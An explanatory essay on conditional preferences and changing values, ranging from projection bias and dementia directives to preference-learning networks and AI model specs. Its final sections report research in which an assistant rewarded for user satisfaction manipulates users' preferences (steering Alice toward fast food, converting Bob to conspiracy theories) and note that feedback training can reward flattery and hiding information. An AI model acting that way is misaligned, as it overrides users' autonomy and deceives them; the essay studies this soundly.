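People tend to judge their future preferences by their present ones, a tendency psychologists call projection bias. In a 1998 experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week. Those who were hungry when they chose were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even if the snack was for a time of day when they would not be hungry.

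A mistake about next week's appetite may not show how people think about lasting changes in their values, because hunger comes and goes every day and the workers lost little by guessing wrong. Still, projection could keep a person from forming conditional preferences. She may not try because she doesn't expect to change, or she may try and fail, as Pettigrew's brother did with broccoli.

In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described a related mistake, the end-of-history illusion. They asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, or would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. In one study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see a band today that had been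 their favourite ten years earlier.

Critics have pointed out that the comparison relies on memory. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, their reports of past change will exceed predictions of future change even when the predictions are accurate. Predicting little change can also be sensible, because if someone is sure that her taste in music will change but doesn't know in which direction, her present taste is still her best guess. This doesn't explain the $129, however, because a person who expected her taste to change in some unknown way should pay less for a distant concert.

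If the illusion is real, it helps explain why so many people have gaps. A person who believes she has finished changing has no reason to decide what should happen if she changes. But the illusion need not affect her answer when someone asks her for a conditional preference, because she only has to suppose that the change has happened. She can answer well even if she thinks the change is unlikely.

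She may still picture the change wrongly. In interviews for *Relating to the end of life through advance care planning*, several people with dementia described their future selves as helpless or insignificant. According to the study, these images may not match how people with advanced dementia experience their lives. In *Advance Care Planning in Dementia*, people with early dementia wanted life-saving treatment less often in imagined future conditions than in their present one, and found it hard to think about their future selves.

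### Experiences that nobody can value beforehand

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people sometimes face a more basic problem than bias. A person can learn what some experiences are like only by having them. If she wants to choose according to what each outcome would be like for her, she can't assign a value to such an outcome beforehand. Some experiences also change what she values, so she doesn't know which values to use when choosing. Becoming a parent may present both problems.

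In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew illustrates the first problem with a bet. If a coin lands heads, he wins toast with Vegemite, which he has never tasted, and if it lands tails, he loses £1. He knows how much he would mind losing £1 but not how much he would like the toast. He proposes treating his own future liking as another unknown fact about the world and estimating it from what other people report. For example, if 70% of people in a suitable survey value being a parent highly, he can be 70% confident that he would too.

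Paul objects that a person who decides like this isn't choosing authentically, because she relies on statistics about strangers instead of consulting her own point of view. Pettigrew replies that he uses the strangers' reports to find out about himself. If he learned that the strangers differed from him in every other respect, he would stop relying on their reports, which he wouldn't do if he were simply deferring to the majority.

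Talking to people who have had an experience can help, but it has limits. Doctors who offer psychotherapy with psychedelic drugs face the same difficulty when they ask patients to consent, and some ethicists have suggested that new patients speak to former ones. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* supports this suggestion but argues that patients cannot know part of what the experience is like until they have it.

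This matters less than it seems for many conditional preferences. Nora can prefer the house on the lane, given that she loves quiet, without knowing what it is like to love quiet. She only has to know which house that taste would favour, and she can infer this from the condition. A person who defers to her later self needs almost no understanding of what it is like to have her later preferences.

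Paul's argument is a bigger problem when each option comes with its own set of preferences, as in the case of the philosopher choosing between Oxford and Sweden. She can't directly judge the value of the fiddler's life to the extent that it depends on how that life would feel.

Bykvist and Stefánsson reply to Paul that people care about more than how an outcome feels. The philosopher might care about telling the truth, doing work that lasts, or living near her ageing parents, and she can know about these things without knowing what it is like to be a fiddler. Paul accepts that a strong desire for something other than an experience, such as the wish to have an heir, can make a choice rational. So the disagreement is partly about how much of a typical decision depends on such desires. If the philosopher mainly wants to know whether she would enjoy herself in Sweden, the reply doesn't help her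 much.

The reply is most useful for ideals. A man who wants to be honest even if he comes to prefer cheating doesn't need to know how pleasant a cheat's life is. His preference doesn't depend on that pleasure, so failing to imagine it can't make him wrong about the preference.

Ethicists have continued this argument in debates about dementia. Walsh, in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, rejects the usual view among philosophers that the wishes a patient had at the onset of the disease should be decisive. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* reports that she considers dementia a transformative experience, so people who write "I don't want to live that way" can hardly know what living that way will be like. Persad (2020), in *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience*, replies that the reasons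 to honour many directives still hold even if she is right about this.

Both can be right, because people refuse treatment for different reasons. If Margo refused it because she expected to be miserable, her evident happiness removes her reason for refusing. But if she refused because she wanted her life to end while she could still recognise her children, she could have foreseen that she would be happy and still refused.

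## Could an AI assistant find out a person's conditional preferences?

Margo's directive covered dementia but not the situation that arose, in which she was happy with dementia and asked for treatment. An AI assistant that had talked with her for years could have described that situation and asked what she wanted. It could also ask Nora about growing fond of quiet, or the philosopher about becoming a fiddler, and later act on their answers.

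Whether asking a person about her conditional preferences would help depends on the questions. An assistant could ask dozens of sensible ones and still not know what she should do.

### Which questions to ask

Suppose the philosopher has four options: Oxford, Sweden, a law firm and a farm. Each would give her a different preference set, and she knows which. Four options and four preference sets make 16 option-preference pairs. To learn her conditional preferences, the assistant holds each preference set fixed in turn and asks her to compare the options two at a time. That takes six questions per set, or 24 in all.

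The assistant would then know how she ranks the options given any of the four sets of preferences, but not which option she should choose. Only four of the 16 pairs can come about: Oxford with a philosopher's preferences, Sweden with a fiddler's, and so on. Comparing each of these four with the others takes six more questions, because none of the original 24 compares pairs with different preference sets. If she only wants to know which pair is best, three questions are enough. The assistant can compare two pairs, then compare the better one with the third, and the better of those with the fourth.

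If her preferences would change in the same way whatever she chose, the assistant would need to ask only the six questions about that one preference set.

Uncertainty makes the task much bigger. If any option might leave her with any of the four preference sets, all 16 pairs may matter. She also needs to know how much better one pair is than another, so that she can weigh how good an outcome is against how likely it is. The assistant could assign her best pair a value of 1 and her worst a value of 0, and then use gambles to place the other 14 between them. It would also need the probability of each preference set given each option, which takes 12 numbers because the four probabilities for an option must add up to 1. She need not supply these herself, since people who have made similar moves may know more about them.

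Few people would answer all 14 questions, and Randell's objection to measuring value with gambles applies to each one. But the assistant can often stop early. If she values every pair that includes Oxford above every pair that includes the farm, no probabilities could make the farm the better choice.

### Conditional preferences as a network

Computer scientists have a way to represent statements like Nora's. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) describe "conditional preference networks", which they designed for users who lack the patience to rank every outcome or assign numbers. A CP-net describes each outcome by several variables. For each variable, the person names its parents, the other variables that her preference about it depends on. She then ranks the variable's values for each combination of its parents' values.

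Their simplest example is a dinner with soup and wine. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup whatever the wine. She prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup, so soup is the parent of wine. Each statement applies "all else being equal", so it compares only dinners that are otherwise the same.

For the philosopher's original choice, the two variables are the option and the preference set she comes to have. Suppose that her conditional preferences are deferential, and that she would rather have a philosopher's preferences wherever she lives. These statements rank all four pairs:

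1. Oxford with a philosopher's preferences beats Sweden with a philosopher's preferences, because she prefers Oxford given those preferences.
2. Sweden with a philosopher's preferences beats Sweden with a fiddler's, because she would rather have a philosopher's preferences wherever she lives.
3. Sweden with a fiddler's preferences beats Oxford with a fiddler's preferences, because she prefers Sweden given those preferences.

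It follows that Oxford with a philosopher's preferences is better than Sweden with a fiddler's, so she should go to Oxford. She reaches this answer without numbers. If she would rather have a fiddler's preferences wherever she lives, then by the same reasoning she should go to Sweden.

The second statement is a lot for her to accept, though. She has to think that, if she lived in Sweden, it would be better to be a fiddler who longed for philosophy than one who loved fiddling. Many people would want whichever preferences suited the life they were leading.

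Suppose the philosopher is like this, and only wants her career and her preferences to match. She prefers a philosopher's preferences in Oxford and a fiddler's in Sweden, and each variable is now a parent of the other in the network. She prefers both matching pairs to both mismatched pairs, but her conditional preferences don't rank the matching pairs against each other. These two best outcomes are the ones she has to choose between.

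A network can also leave a choice open when neither variable depends on the other. Pettigrew describes a man who prefers to remain childless but would like to have a parent's preferences. If neither wish depends on the other, his best outcome is to be childless with a parent's preferences. But if he can acquire those preferences only by having a child, he has to give up one of the two things he wants. As Boutilier and colleagues point out, "all else being equal" statements don't settle such trade-offs.

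With two options and two preference sets, four questions compare pairs that differ in just one respect. The philosopher could answer them in 16 ways. Ten of these settle her choice between the two attainable pairs, four leave it open, and two rank the pairs in a circle. Comparing the two attainable pairs directly would take one question.

### Learning the network from answers

Real choices involve more variables, such as income, working hours and distance from family, and a person may not know how her preferences about them depend on one another. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) studies how a program can discover the whole network by asking questions. In a membership query, the program asks which of two outcomes the user prefers. In an equivalence query, the program shows her a complete network and asks whether it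 is right. If it isn't, she has to give an example that the network gets wrong.

Frédéric Koriche and Bruno Zanuttini had already shown that a program can't efficiently learn networks without loops from equivalence queries alone. If it can also use membership queries, the number of questions it needs grows slowly as irrelevant variables are added. But an equivalence query requires a person to check a complete diagram of their own preferences, which few people could do. Alanazi and colleagues therefore developed methods that use only membership queries and need close to the fewest possible. They argue that no such method can match the slow growth of Koriche and Zanuttini's.

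The smallest possible number of queries varies greatly with how many other things each preference depends on. Alanazi and colleagues calculate the VC dimension, which here is the largest number of comparisons for which every combination of answers fits some network. For n variables with two values each, and no limit on the number of parents, it is 2ⁿ − 1. By a general theorem, a program needs at least about 0.415 times this many queries, which is at least 425 for ten variables. If each of the ten has at most one parent, the same calculation gives a minimum of only eight, though the true minimum may be higher. An assistant therefore has a realistic chance of learning someone's conditional preferences only if each depends on few other things.

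These methods are also limited for choices like the philosopher's, because they only ask about "swaps", which are pairs of outcomes that differ in a single variable. Her attainable pairs differ in both the option and the preference set, so the program would never ask her to compare them. It could learn her network perfectly and still not determine her choice. The methods suit independent changes better, because a person then compares options with her preference set held fixed.

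Alanazi and colleagues also show how a program that learns simple networks can cope with a limited number of wrong or missing answers. This helps if Nora misreads or skips a question, but it helps less if she has no preference to report. An assistant should let her say that she doesn't know, and if she doesn't answer, it should not assume that she has a preference it has yet to discover.

### Answers that depend on the wording

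Seriously ill patients often chose whichever option was already ticked on a form, and an assistant's wording could affect people in the same way. It might ask Nora, "If you come to love quiet, would you rather live on the lane?" or "If you lose your taste for company, would you rather live away from your friends?" Both questions could describe the same two option-preference pairs, so if she says yes to the first and no to the second, neither answer is much of a guide.

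As a precaution, the assistant could ask each important question in two wordings, each with the options in both orders, preferably weeks apart. The six direct questions about four careers would then become 24. If her answers were inconsistent, the assistant shouldn't act on them. Consistent answers still wouldn't prove that she had the preference all along, since she might remember what she said the first time.

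The assistant also has to avoid recording a prediction as a conditional preference. Suppose it asks the man in Brandt's example what music he will want at his fiftieth birthday party, and he says "rock and roll". If it treats this as an instruction and his taste later changes, it might play him rock and roll even though, when it asked, he already preferred to have easy listening if his taste changed.

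### Predicting the answer instead

Researchers in medical ethics have proposed tools that predict what patients would want when it is too late to ask them. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about their circumstances, values and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various imagined situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would have chosen.

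Critics objected that a patient's treatment should reflect her own values, not those of people who share her age or religion. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. It would use a language model trained further on material about the patient. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a critique, mentions her social media posts as one possible source.

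In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, supporters of the personalised version call it a kind of "digital psychological twin". It would be used to match the patient's care to the preferences she had when she could last decide for herself. But this doesn't settle Margo's case, because a model could correctly predict her earlier refusal without showing whether she meant it to stand if she later asked for treatment.

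A predictor could try to answer that question too, but it would need suitable evidence. People's old messages and posts rarely include what they would want to happen if they changed their minds. Researchers could ask about this directly in surveys, but people disagree. The American adults who imagined having Alzheimer's disease were split almost evenly over their own later refusals, so predicting the majority's answer for everyone would have been wrong for nearly half of them.

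Predicting what someone would have said is also different from finding out what she preferred. If the earlier Margo had never considered the matter, the model would still produce an answer, and her doctors might mistake it for her wish. The assistant could reduce this problem by using its predictions while she can still reply. It could look for situations in which her answer is hard to predict and would affect her care, and ask her about those. That would also help with directives, which, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, often don't address the situation that arises.

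### Has the condition come true?

Suppose Nora tells her assistant to reserve a house on the lane if she comes to prefer quiet. A few months later, the assistant notices that she has left three parties early and bought earplugs. She may have come to prefer quiet, or she may just be tired.

How sure the assistant would have to be depends on her own valuations. Given a taste for quiet, she values the lane 12 more than the bars. Given her present tastes, she values the bars 10 more than the lane. If p is the probability that she has come to prefer quiet for good, the lane is the better choice when 12p is greater than 10(1 − p), or p is above about 0.45.

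The assistant can use the same numbers to decide when to ask her. If p is 0.45, the assistant would leave her among the bars, and the expected loss from not knowing the truth would be 0.45 × 12 = 5.4. If p is 0.05, the expected loss is only 0.6. So asking her is well worth it in the first case but may be a nuisance in the second.

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and added guidance on using memories of earlier conversations. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that a model should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user describes it as one. The model should distinguish what the user has told it from what it has inferred, and it should state its assumption or ask when a matter is unclear, sensitive or costly. For example, an agent that pays bills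 automatically should check with the user if the payee's bank details change.

By this standard, the assistant should ask Nora about the earplugs before it reserves anything. Cornelißen also quotes OpenAI's warning that its models do not yet fully follow the document, so a user can't assume that her model will follow it.

Asking works less well when the change affects the person's judgement. Someone who wants to be treated if she becomes manic may deny that she is manic when it happens. She would need to choose someone in advance to decide whether she was. She could also name a visible sign, such as three nights without sleep, but that could mislead too, since a new baby might be keeping her awake.

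### When a new request contradicts an old instruction

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

Alice's instruction covers the conflict more clearly than Margo's did, because she said what should happen if she asked for the opposite. But it may be broader than she intended. She was probably thinking of late-night cravings. She may not have meant the assistant to refuse if her doctor told her she had recovered, or if she decided after months of thought that her diet wasn't worth the trouble.

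Developers' guidance is generally to follow the present request, with some room to question it. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version of the Model Spec gave explicit instructions priority over implicit ones, and then later instructions priority over earlier ones. Under that rule, Alice gets her fast food. The rule lets people change their minds easily but prevents them from binding themselves. An assistant that followed it would be no use to Parfit's nobleman, because it would revoke his document as soon as he asked.

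OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the October 2026 revision as a way to help models use judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes a passage about a user who wants to do something now that she might regret, such as send an angry email. The model may point out what she could be overlooking and help her reconsider, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made.

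That is sensible advice about the email, where only the model's prediction conflicts with the user's request. In Alice's case, the request conflicts with her own earlier decision. She told the assistant in advance that she might regret the fast food, so it doesn't have to guess. The warning against substituting its own judgement for hers therefore doesn't determine which of her two decisions it should follow.

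Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models has a similar gap. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to consider a user's immediate desires, deeper goals and long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. They also ask it to respect her right to make decisions about her own life, but Alice exercised that right on both occasions.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a general-purpose assistant should be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant, rather than with the preferences of the person it serves. A good human assistant would presumably remind Alice of her earlier instruction and ask whether anything had changed. If she insisted, however, people might disagree about what a good assistant would do. We expect a waiter to bring the burger, but a coach Alice had hired to keep her to her diet might reasonably argue with her.

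The best time to resolve this is when Alice gives her first instruction. The assistant could ask what would count as a real change of mind and how she wants to be able to cancel the arrangement. She might choose to require a day's wait or her doctor's agreement, as the nobleman needs his wife's consent to revoke his document. The assistant could then refuse a request driven by a midnight craving and still accept a considered decision. This wouldn't prove that refusing was best for her, but it would be the kind of refusal she had asked for.

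### When the assistant causes the change

So far, Alice has changed her mind on her own, but Carroll and colleagues also imagine a case in which her assistant changes it. The assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she ends up eating fast food regularly without guilt. She is content, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

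Carroll and colleagues analyse such cases by extending a standard model of a system that acts step by step and earns rewards. In their version, the person has a cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. How she evaluates the system's actions depends on her cognitive state, and those actions can change that state.

Their simplest example is a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates being shown them at −100, but they turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at 100. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to him at first, and the system adds up his ratings at each moment. Showing him the theories then totals 0 after two steps, the same as doing nothing, and 100 after three. Over three or more steps, the system's best policy is therefore to convert him.

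Bob's two selves have conflicting conditional preferences, and the system's actions determine which self exists. The original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe in them, while the converted Bob wants it always to show them to him, even if he stops believing. Each overrules the other, as the philosopher and the fiddler do when each has ideals about how to live.

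Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could give such a system:

| Objective | What the system tries to satisfy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her preferences at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Her preferences at the end | Ignores what she wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | Her preferences at the start | Can hold her to views she has outgrown |
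| Natural shifts | The preferences she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her preferences at each moment, without altering how they develop | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Her present preferences about the next step only | Makes the system less capable and still allows some influence |
| Privileged reward | One preference set that the developer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set that is |
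| Unambiguous improvement | Every preference set she could have, compared with doing nothing | May permit only doing nothing |

They conclude that all eight either risk encouraging unwanted influence or make the system too cautious. The real-time objective resembles diagonalism, because it judges each moment by the person's attitude at that moment. But Bykvist assumes that the person's attitudes are autonomous, so he could refuse to count the converted Bob's ratings if manipulation produced them. A recommendation system that learns from clicks has no way to check whether the attitudes behind them are autonomous.

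Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a simple class of cases, the real-time objective will favour changing a person if this raises her average rating in the long run and the system plans far enough ahead. Suppose making Nora love quiet would cause a one-time loss of 20 points through discomfort, but would make each later evening 0.1 points better. After 200 evenings, the improvements would offset the loss, and every further evening would add a net gain.

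Planning for a shorter period removes only some of these incentives. A misleading headline can get a click immediately but reduce the reader's trust later. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose that headline, whereas one that plans further ahead may learn to avoid it.

Conditional preferences could improve on the initial-reward objective in some cases. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would dislike being one. A system that follows his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, though he then rates his life at −10 at every step. An assistant could first ask Derek whether he wants to be a poet given that he would dislike it. He may say yes if his ambition is an ideal. Otherwise, the question could save him from years of work he would dislike.

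But conditional preferences don't protect people from influence. Nora wants to live on the lane if she comes to love quiet. An assistant could persuade her to love quiet, then find her a house there, and still follow her conditional preference exactly. It would do this without her permission, since she told it only which house she wanted given each taste.

The assistant would therefore need to ask her separately which changes it may encourage. Nora might also want the cause of a change to count. She could defer to a taste for quiet that came with age, but not to one that developed because her assistant spent a year recommending early nights. If the assistant distinguished these two causes for each of the philosopher's four preference sets, the 16 option-preference pairs would become 32 cases.

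Asking people these questions can influence them. Carroll and colleagues note that developers often train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, which can reward flattery, a confident manner or hiding information. An assistant trained this way might learn to ask Nora questions in a way that led her to give answers that were agreeable or easy to act on.

Even a neutral question could change a person's preferences if the assistant asked it often enough. If it asked Nora every week whether she had come to prefer quiet, she might start to notice the noise. Developers could test for this by randomly assigning users to be asked either every week or once a year. If more of the weekly group came to prefer quiet, the questions would be causing some of the changes they were supposed to detect.
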